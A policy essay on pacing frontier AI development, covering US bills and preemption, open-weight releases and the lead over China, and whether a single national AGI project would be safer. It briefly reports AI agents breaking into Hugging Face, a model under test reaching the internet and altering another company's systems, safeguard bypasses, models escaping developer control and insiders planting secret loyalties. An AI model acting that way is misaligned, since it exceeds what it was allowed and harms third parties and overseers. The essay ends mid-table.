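Members of Congress have proposed several bills on frontier AI, but none that would set a pace for its development is near passage. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend some state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and Restrepo thought it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier models (*The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the act and pushed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER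 Act*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell proposed her own framework in the autumn.

The main dispute is over preemption, or whether a federal law should override state laws. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that it should, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Amodei thinks a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", which would let states set stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes that passage with approval.

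Preemption matters less to the race than the dispute over it suggests. A cautious company needs its rivals to face the same rule, and a strict California law would ensure that, because no frontier developer is likely to give up selling there. Fifty different reporting forms are a nuisance, but equally so for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The main weakness of state laws is that Washington can override them. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress should act instead of the states, since AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Their argument is persuasive for limits on the pace of AI development, but it is not a good reason to suspend state disclosure laws before Congress has passed anything to replace them.

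Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill, but the president can veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto to make light rules more likely. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". A disclosure or testing law in 2027 therefore seems possible, but a speed limit seems unlikely unless there is another serious incident.

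### The cigarette advertising ban

The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising is a standard example of a law that freed companies from an expensive contest. In 1970 American cigarette companies spent $361 million on advertising and promotion, more than half of it on television. Much of this spending only moved smokers between brands, but a company that stopped alone would have lost customers. In 1969 the industry offered to stop all its television and radio advertising, and asked for protection from antitrust law so that the companies could act jointly. Congress instead banned the commercials, starting on 2 January 1971.

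At first the ban worked much as the payoff table predicts. Spending fell by 30% in 1971, to $252 million. Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin's *Finessing the Political System* (1988) found that tobacco shares did unusually well as the ban approached, which suggests that investors expected the companies to gain from it. Woodrow Eckard's *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991) concluded that the industry became less competitive because established brands could defend their positions more easily.

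The savings did not last. The companies moved their money to magazines, billboards and promotions, and by 1975 they were spending $491 million, about as much as in 1970 when adjusted for inflation. Shi Qi's *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (2013) attributes the rebound partly to companies learning how to use the media still open to them.

Public health gained little at first, because the ban also ended most of the anti-smoking messages that broadcasters carrying cigarette commercials had been required to air since 1967. Annual cigarette consumption per adult fell from about 4,280 in 1967 to 3,985 in 1970, then rose to almost 4,150 by 1973. James Hamilton's *The Demand for Cigarettes* (1972) found that the messages had discouraged smoking more than the advertising had encouraged it.

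A mandate can stop a contest that no company could leave on its own, and the companies may welcome it. But they will compete in whatever way the law still allows, and a rule that suits them can leave the public worse off. The ban was also much easier to enforce than a limit on AI would be, because anyone with a television could spot a violation, while nobody outside an AI company can watch it train a model. With the chance of detection close to 100%, even a modest penalty was enough to enforce the ban.

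### Capture and small companies

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) also asks who would benefit most from Amodei's rules.

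Anthropic gave its critics some evidence in October 2026, when Politico obtained a bill the company had quietly drafted for Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would override some state laws, and developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

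The thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people also appear in SB 53, where they define the risks that companies must assess and report. Anthropic's draft would have used them to limit what the government could stop. A model still in training seldom poses an imminent risk to anyone, so the government could hardly have used such a law to slow development. Safety advocates said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

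Amodei's November principles are much less convenient for his company. They would let the government block a training run even when it poses no imminent risk. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they obeyed every safety rule. The suspicion of regulatory capture therefore fits the October draft fairly well and the November essay poorly. Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill will be better evidence than either document.

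A safety rule could hurt small companies even if nobody designed it to. Mingdong He, whose paper is summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (2026), points to the EU's data protection law, whose compliance costs weigh less on larger companies. If testing and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.06% of revenue for Anthropic and 10% for a company with $500 million in revenue. He thinks lawmakers should prohibit dangerous conduct, which any company can avoid, rather than require a license, which favors companies that can afford the process.

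Exempting small companies from disclosure rules, as California has done, solves most of this problem. An exemption from limits on pace works less well if it depends on revenue, because a startup with rich investors could train a frontier model before earning anything. A limit that starts at a given level of capability would not affect small companies until they reached the frontier, when it would apply to them as it does to everyone else. Prohibiting specific conduct would also cost less to administer than licensing. The waiting period is close to such a prohibition, while the capability thresholds are closer to a licence.

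### Slow laws and internal models

Amodei compares American lawmaking to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act.

Congress can partly solve this by writing the purpose and the penalties into the statute and letting an agency adjust the numbers. For example, the agency could extend the proposed waiting period without a new law. But Congress would have to tell the agency when to extend it, or the courts could strike down the law, as the Supreme Court did with the industrial codes of the 1930s.

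A faster law could still fail if it covered only released models. Companies would then keep racing with models they use internally, just as cigarette companies moved their spending to magazines. Anthropic, for example, has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but after the 14-day wait, its own researchers can use a model that customers can't buy. A strict release rule might even make this worse, because a company that can't sell its best model has more computing power free for research.

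Existing laws barely deal with companies' internal use of their AI models. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use, but lets that use continue. The EU's act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Amodei's principles would close this gap because they apply from the start of training, and embedded evaluators would make violations easier to catch. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei published the principles, Google DeepMind attributed the recent leap in its Gemini models to AI helping to improve itself. If only one company gave up that help, it would soon progress more slowly than its rivals.

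### Rivals abroad

An American law can't make Chinese developers slow down at home. The EU's law applies to Chinese companies that sell models in Europe, but they can still train whatever they like. A uniform American rule therefore removes the penalty for caution that American companies impose on one another, but not the penalty that comes from Chinese competition.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that governments worry about this far too much. He calls their mistake the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In his view, it makes sense only if three things are true:

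- Deregulation creates a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI spreads too fast for that, and that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Rules slow innovation a lot. He replies that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards did not kill the car industry.
- Being ahead makes a country safer even without safeguards. He replies that unregulated AI would help hostile states spread disinformation, make biological weapons easier to build, and end with systems that nobody can control.

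Abiri's "Mutually Assured Deregulation" argues that when each country drops its rules because the other might, both become less safe. He concludes that the only way to win is not to play. That would be bad advice in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country that stopped deregulating on its own would do worst. Abiri is in effect claiming that countries aren't in one, because a country that drops its safeguards harms itself whatever its rival does.

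His argument is convincing for disclosure and testing, which take little time and protect the country that requires them. It is weaker for limits on pace, because these are meant to slow development. If leads disappear within months, a country gains little by giving up safety to get one, but it also has little time to spend on safety before rivals catch up.

Amodei wants to combine his rules with tighter controls on chip exports, which would slow China too. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. It is about five months based on Epoch AI's scores. In the earlier example, a 75-day waiting period would delay American companies by two and a half months over six generations of models. That would use up half of a five-month lead if China did not slow down.

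## Do American open-weight releases give the lead away?

American open-weight models give away little of the lead at present, because Chinese developers publish better ones. That could change quickly if chip controls pushed China further behind or if the leading American companies slowed down. One American company that kept publishing its models could then give away most of the country's lead.

### How a release shrinks the lead

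A developer that sells access to a closed model can monitor users, ban them and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, because anyone can copy the weights and run them privately. A rival country can therefore use the best open-weight model in the world, however weak its own developers are. In practice, it is only as far behind as the better of that model and its own developers' best model.

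| Situation | China's own developers | Best American open-weight model | Lead in usable models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All American models are closed | 8 months behind | None | 8 months |
| A US company publishes an old model | 8 months behind | 10 months behind | 8 months |
| A US company publishes a recent model | 8 months behind | 3 months behind | 3 months |
| The same, with tighter chip controls | 14 months behind | 3 months behind | 3 months |

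A single release shortens the lead only temporarily. If a US company publishes a model 3 months behind the frontier, the lead drops from 8 months to 3. It then grows by a month every month as American companies keep advancing, and returns to 8 after five months, when Chinese developers would have reached the published model's level on their own. A company that publishes a new model every few months keeps the lead near 3 months.

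The loss is greater during a slowdown. Suppose the leading American companies run at half speed while another American company, 3 months behind them, continues at full speed. It catches up after 6 months. At that point the United States is still 5 months ahead of China if the company has kept its models closed, but it loses that lead if the company publishes them.

An open-weight release immediately reduces the American lead in what China can use, and more slowly reduces the lead in what China can build. In these examples, Chinese developers would still be 8 months behind in their own work, at least at first. They could adapt the published model, study its design and use it as a research assistant, but they would need chips for much of this, and the United States has far more of them. As models do more of the research, the lead in what China can use and the lead in what it can build will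 converge.

### Who publishes, and why

Meta changed its policy on publishing model weights twice in 2026. It had published its Llama models since 2023, but in April it launched a closed model, Muse Spark, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Meta went back to publishing weights in August, and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models. In October Meta published a version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

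Fortune (2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to have a political argument for government support. Because Meta has advertising income, it also gives up little by publishing a model, and a free model puts pressure on its rivals' prices. Other companies behind the leaders have the same incentive. A company in fifth place can't charge much for its model, but it can take customers from the leaders by giving the model away. If the leaders slowed down, its model would be closer to the best available, and more customers would switch.

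Nvidia gains in another way when models spread, because it sells chips to the companies that run them. *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia is paying $6 billion to license technology from the start-up Poolside. Nvidia is also hiring more than 100 of Poolside's engineers to build an open-weight model that can compete with China's. Reflection AI, a start-up that Nvidia backs, released its first model, Beam, in October. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that large businesses increasingly like open models because these let them control their data and costs.

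| Developer | Open-weight models | Main reason to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Llama, Muse Spark Open | Undercuts the leaders at little cost to its advertising business |
| Nvidia | Nemotron | More demand for chips |
| Reflection AI | Beam | Business and government customers who want to run their own model |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Inkling | Customers who want to adapt a model to their own work |
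| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Keeps developers who might otherwise choose a Chinese model |
| Google | Gemma | Attracts developers with small models while the best ones stay closed |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo | None; a nonprofit that publishes its training data and code for research |

On 24 July 2026, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models, 25 companies and organizations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". One signatory, Meta, had offered a closed version of Muse Spark to outside developers since 9 July, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in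 support of open-weight AI* (2026). Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, so a simple account of commercial interest doesn't fully explain who signed.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the samples.

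When Epoch required the open model to have a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points on its index, or about seven months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Six or seven months seems a better estimate than four. Even that may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't release some of their best closed models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores.

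Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, from October. On cyberattack skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models and was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

These figures mostly measure how far behind Chinese developers are, because they make the best open-weight models. In Epoch's May data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, a gap of about nine months. The gap has since narrowed, but the American models still seem to be behind. Reflection told Forlini that Beam's scores were similar to those of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had already replaced in August. Meta claims only the American record for Muse Spark Open. Its best listed model was roughly level with Kimi K3 in September, though, and Meta may have published a better version since.

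### What American releases have given China

Chinese developers have used American weights when those were the best available. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese military had built ChatBIT, a military chatbot, on a version of Meta's Llama 2. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce the license on a copy in China. In January 2025 DeepSeek built some of the smaller versions of its R1 reasoning model on Llama and others on Alibaba's Qwen.

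Llama probably didn't close much of the gap. The ChatBIT researchers used a small model that was more than a year old by the time of the report, and DeepSeek trained the full R1 from its own base model. By September 2025, Qwen had overtaken Llama in downloads on Hugging Face, according to Sun Zhanqing (2026), writing for the Chinese site Huxiu.

OpenAI gave away even less with gpt-oss. It published the model on 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5, which scored 9 points higher on Epoch's index. In July, Alibaba had already published a Qwen model that scored 5 points higher than gpt-oss.

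A new American release now gives China something only if it is better in some respect than the models China already has. Chinese developers are short of chips, so a model that needs less computing power to run could help them more than a slightly more capable one. Reflection says Beam is three to four times as efficient as other Western open models, but it did not compare Beam's efficiency with that of Chinese models.

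American open-weight models could become much more valuable to China if its own models fall further behind. Ahmed thinks Chinese models might fall nine months behind the frontier. If they did, and Meta published a model five months behind, the release would give away four months of the lead. Anthropic hopes tighter chip controls will lengthen the lead, but China could still use whatever American companies published, and the better the controls worked, the more months a release would give away.

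### Distillation and theft

A closed model can also leak, through distillation or theft.

| | What a rival gets | Who gets it | How the developer can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open release | The whole model | Everyone | By not publishing |
| Distillation | A model trained to imitate the original's outputs | Anyone who can question the original enough | Partly, by detecting and banning accounts |
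| Theft | The whole model, perhaps before its release | The thief | With security good enough to keep the thief out |

Distillation is a normal way to make a smaller model. Meta distilled the models it published in August from its own Muse Spark. The dispute is about developers who distil someone else's closed model in breach of its owner's terms. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The open-weights letter accepts that unlawful extraction is a legitimate concern, but asks policymakers not to restrict distillation.

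A developer that distills a model gets less than one that downloads its weights. It needs its own base model and enough chips to train it, and it usually sees only the text the original produces. With the weights, it could also see the probability the original gives to every possible next word, which would teach the new model more from each example.

Holding back a closed model limits distillation, since outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use, but it does nothing to prevent theft. A thief who took the best unreleased model would cut the lead in usable models to zero, and the victim might not find out for months. A country that banned open releases without improving its companies' security would therefore stop the most visible leak but remain exposed to theft, the most dangerous one.

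### The case for publishing

Some safety research requires a model's weights, because the researchers need to examine or change its internal workings. AISI says part of its work depends on open models. Most of these researchers don't need a frontier model, though, and could learn a great deal from one that is six months old.

The open-weights letter also argues that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves a critical technology in the hands of a few providers, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the same article quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, objecting that attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a hospital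 can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

The delay between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, and recent evidence suggests they need it. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

The argument with the most political support is that the world will build on open models anyway, so they should be American. Forlini reports that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Tencent make the most popular open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Nvidia comes next, and the second most popular American model, gpt-oss, ranks nineteenth. If American companies stopped releasing open models, most of these users would probably choose a Chinese model instead of paying for Claude.

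This is a good reason to match the best Chinese open-weight model, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a better one. An American company could compete on price, reliability and trust at the level of capability China already has, and the lead would hardly change. The risk is that developers in both countries keep publishing slightly better models to win users from each other.

### Tests, staged access and delay

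Before releasing a model, a developer can test what it could do in the wrong hands. The developer has to assume that users will remove the safeguards, which can take minutes. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. They found that it still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and only slightly better in biology than other open models.

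The government doesn't appear to require anything similar. MacCarthy writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the federal voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models. He thinks this makes no sense, because publishing a model doesn't make it safer. He answers the objection that users can strip out an open model's safeguards by saying that they can defeat a closed model's safeguards too. That reply is weak, since the developer of a closed model can ban those users and fix the flaw. A better reply is that the government should test open models without their safeguards.

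With staged access, a developer first offers a model as a closed service, then gives the weights to vetted researchers, and publishes them only if nothing serious goes wrong. The closed stage is useful because the developer can still change or withdraw the model. During a cybersecurity test, Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this in August, while the model was still closed. The research stage is riskier because the weights can leak. In 2023 Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, and the weights were on a public message board about a week later.

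The simplest way to protect the lead is to delay publication. If Chinese developers are eight months behind, an American company can publish a model that is eight months behind the frontier without shrinking the lead. But a fixed delay in calendar months would work poorly during a slowdown. If progress ran at half speed, a six-month-old model would be only three months of normal progress behind the frontier, so the rule would give away the most just when the country was trying to use its lead. A better rule would let a company publish a model once a Chinese developer had reached the same capability, although this would also require an official measure of Chinese progress.

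### Can the government block a release?

No federal law clearly lets the government stop an American company from publishing weights. Export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public. Even the withdrawn Biden-era rule on model weights exempted models that their developers had published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

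The Commerce Department could send a developer a letter before it releases a model's weights, like the letter that took Fable 5 offline in June. A court might not allow this, and one of Anthropic's customers has already challenged the June letter as beyond the government's authority. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, warns that if Commerce now treats models as controlled technology, the precedent could affect many more than one or two developers.

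A developer could also invoke the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish that "code is speech", a principle it now applies to AI models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. That distinction is plausible, because people write algorithms to be read, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that a training run produces. They would still class a limit on open release as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, and they usually expect an agency that imposes one to decide quickly and a judge to review the decision promptly.

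Congress could create a clearer power, such as the one Amodei proposed in June to block models that fail third-party safety tests. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller objects that such a power would suppress open models. The objection is serious because monitoring and account bans can help a closed model pass but not an open one.

But Amodei's test would not directly protect the national lead. A model could pass on all four dangers the test covers and still be several months ahead of any model in China. To stop its release, Congress would have to make helping a foreign competitor a separate ground for refusal, which would be harder to defend in court than a ban on a model that helps people make weapons.

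The government would also have to act before publication, because afterwards Chinese developers would already have their copies. A later ban might still keep a dangerous model away from most American users. MacCarthy argues that such a ban could work because most people get open models through Hugging Face or run them on American cloud services, which must obey American law.

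## Would a single national project spend the lead better than competing companies?

A single national project probably would not spend the lead better under present conditions. It could stop without fearing an American rival, but nobody can guarantee that it would choose to. A few companies under a common rule could stop almost as reliably and could still catch one another's mistakes.

### What people have proposed

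The oldest proposal is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. The company was worried about a late race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and the promise is hard to apply to a rival that is level with it, as Anthropic is now.

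OpenAI's April 2026 principles don't mention stepping aside, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. That leaves room for a joint pause but doesn't commit OpenAI to one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he could not believe it would leave superintelligence to a start-up. He suggested that the companies might work under contract, as weapons makers do for the Pentagon. He also thought a healthy lead would let the country use part of it for safety. No such project exists yet, though the forecast period has not ended. The government now reviews new models and has forced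 one off the market, but it still lets the companies compete.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, made its first recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Leading AI, cloud and data center companies would get multiyear contracts, and the Defense Department would give their supplies its highest priority rating. The plan would have paid the companies to go faster without necessarily merging them.

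Congress does not appear to have created the program, but the comparison with the Manhattan Project has persisted. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes the energy secretary calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that applies AI to scientific research. It works with AI companies but doesn't combine their frontier development.

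The most drastic proposal is nationalization. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for the government to take the AI companies through the Defense Production Act and pay their owners nothing. But the act no longer lets the government requisition property, and the Constitution requires it to compensate owners for what it takes. At the valuations they have recently reached or sought, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost about $2.75 trillion, roughly half of annual federal revenue.

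In lighter versions of a single project, participants would share only part of the work. A Forethought podcast discusses copying Intelsat, the US-led consortium that countries formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers designs for such a project, but it is a self-described work in progress, and no government has adopted any of them.

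The lightest proposal leaves the companies separate and limits how they use their chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company disclose how it uses its computing power and that an independent auditor verify this. Companies would then shift most of that computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of the total. Amodei prefers capability thresholds instead.

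### What one project would solve

If one project held all of America's frontier development, it could stop for six months and the American frontier would stop with it. Its director would not have to trust a competitor to stop too, and if Congress created the project by statute, antitrust law would not prevent the pause.

Fewer projects also mean fewer chances for one of them to build something disastrous. If five independent projects each ran a 5% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23%. A merged project would have to be more than four times as dangerous as each separate one to cancel that benefit. In practice the benefit is smaller, because companies use similar methods and tend to miss the same dangers. A merged project would also have more computing power, so it might build a more dangerous system than any of the five could.

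A single national project would still face a rival abroad. In Armstrong's model, when every team's capabilities are known, disaster is almost as likely with two bitter enemies (42%) as with five teams that are half as hostile (45%). Companies may mind losing to each other much less than countries do, so if a merger turned a commercial contest into a national one, most of the safety gained from having fewer teams could disappear.

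Security is a better argument for merging. A thief who wants a frontier model can pick the least secure of several leading companies, whereas a single project has fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson accept this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), but they expect a single project to attract earlier and more serious attacks. The Manhattan Project had strict military security, yet Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked inside it, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American one. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could also provide or require strong security at several companies.

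### Would it choose caution?

A project's ability to stop is useful only if its leaders want to use it. Hadshar and Davidson think a project founded to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead. Soon after President Trump returned to office, Axios (2025) reported broad bipartisan support for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI from his administration or Congress. A project created in that political climate would probably hire and promote people who wanted to beat China.

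The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for a single national project. It began largely from fear of a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience at that point.

Today the final decision would belong to President Trump, who rejected Amodei's call for pacing. A later president might be more cautious, but then the country's safety would depend on who held the office. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, because each of them can release a model that might eventually harm millions. She notes that some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and that some other nuclear states require more than one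 person to agree to a launch. Merging the companies would move AI toward the kind of sole authority those legislators want to limit.

A national project could also make China race harder. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They warn that an American race could end with the United States overtaken, at war, or unable to control what it had built. Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond to a merger by speeding up and trying harder to steal models. If they are right, a merger would shrink the American lead.

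### Concentrated power

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They give several reasons:

- No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing.
- The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI.
- It would work more closely with the government, which has only one president.
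- Insiders could more easily give the models secret loyalties, meaning a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, and use them to seize power.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

A law could require outside audits or make the project license its models to competing sellers. Forethought suggests a design in which the central project does only the first, largest stage of training and the safety tests, and private companies adapt and sell the models. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that these protections would be policies, which a powerful project could reverse more easily than it could eliminate real competitors.

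They call their conclusion very uncertain, and it depends partly on how they rank the dangers. Both put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for fewer projects racing.

Companies already check each other to some extent. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and Amazon's researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Scientists inside a national project could run similar tests, but they would need permission to publish embarrassing results.

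A single project could be harder to stop once people relied on it. When Fable 5 went offline for 19 days in June, customers could switch to an OpenAI model. If the whole economy used one project's model, shutting it down would cut off everyone, so officials would hesitate longer.

### Did competition create the lead?

Supporters of the present market can argue that competition produced the American lead, so ending it would leave a smaller lead to spend. Competition probably makes the companies faster, but it cannot by itself explain why they are ahead of China, which by Gul's count has many more strong developers. The clearer difference is that the American companies have more computing power, and a merged project would keep their chips.

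The best-known economic evidence is *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), by Philippe Aghion and four co-authors. They compared 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994, treating thinner profit margins as a sign of more competition. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Aghion and his co-authors argued that competition pushes firms with similar technology to innovate to get ahead of each other, but may discourage a firm that is behind, because it would earn little profit even if it caught up.

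Anthropic and OpenAI are level, so according to the theory, merging them would remove the most productive kind of rivalry. The study measures competition by profit margins, which are a poor measure for AI companies because they lose money largely by investing in growth. Taken at face value, margins would suggest that a merger could help innovation by reducing excessive competition. Innovation in the study peaked at margins of roughly 5%, while OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss was larger than its revenue.

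Later studies have not consistently found the same curve. Juan Correa's *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship* (2012) reexamined the British data and found that innovation rose with competition until the early 1980s, with no clear relationship afterwards. Aamir Hashmi's *Competition and Innovation* (2013) found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. Later evidence supports the explanation for the curve better than the curve itself. In a laboratory experiment that Aghion and other colleagues published in 2018, tougher competition made players who were level invest more and players who were behind invest less.

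Studies of single industries are more useful because they estimate what happens when rivals disappear. Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon's *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011) estimated that Intel would have improved its processors 4.2% faster without AMD, its main rival. Processors last for years, so Intel had to beat its own old chips to sell new ones. An AI monopoly would face less of that pressure, because customers pay by the month or by use and would keep paying for an old model.

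Mitsuru Igami and Kosuke Uetake's *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (2020) examined hard disk makers, which shrank from about a dozen to three in twenty years. They found that innovation increases with the number of firms and then levels off, and that blocking mergers once only three firms remain is about the right policy. By analogy, three frontier developers might keep up most of the present pace of AI progress, though a single one might not. The analogy is loose, because a national project would follow a government mandate instead of trying to maximize profit.

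Pooling chips could make up for some of the innovation lost in a merger. In Parrack's conversion, 3.5 times the computing power gives 1.9 times the research speed, which is close to a square root. If both countries pooled everything, America's ninefold advantage in computing power would make its research about three times as fast as China's. The merged American project could lose more than a third of its productivity to bureaucracy and weaker incentives and still have as large a speed advantage as the leading American company has over its Chinese counterpart today.

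If pooling brought no such gain and the project ran at four-fifths of the present pace, a five-month lead would last 25 months. But frontier development would have slowed by accident. The country would not have chosen when to slow down, and the project might not use the time for safety.

### Slower models, faster adoption

Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that slowing the frontier could help people put AI to good use sooner, and sums this up in a subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." If a hospital needs six months to test a model, connect it to its records and train its staff, and a much better model arrives every three months, the hospital must either keep starting again or finish with a model two generations old. Thompson's overhangs, the capabilities that products don't yet use, are a similar problem for the companies that sell AI.

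The argument is weaker where a new model fits easily into existing software, and some users lose a lot by waiting for a better one. But it suggests that a country could spend part of its lead in model quality and recover some of the economic cost by making better use of the models it has. This favors pacing several companies over merging them, because companies that compete for customers have a stronger reason to help those customers adopt AI.

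### Three arrangements compared

| | Ability to stop | Who could catch a mistake | Harm if it errs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
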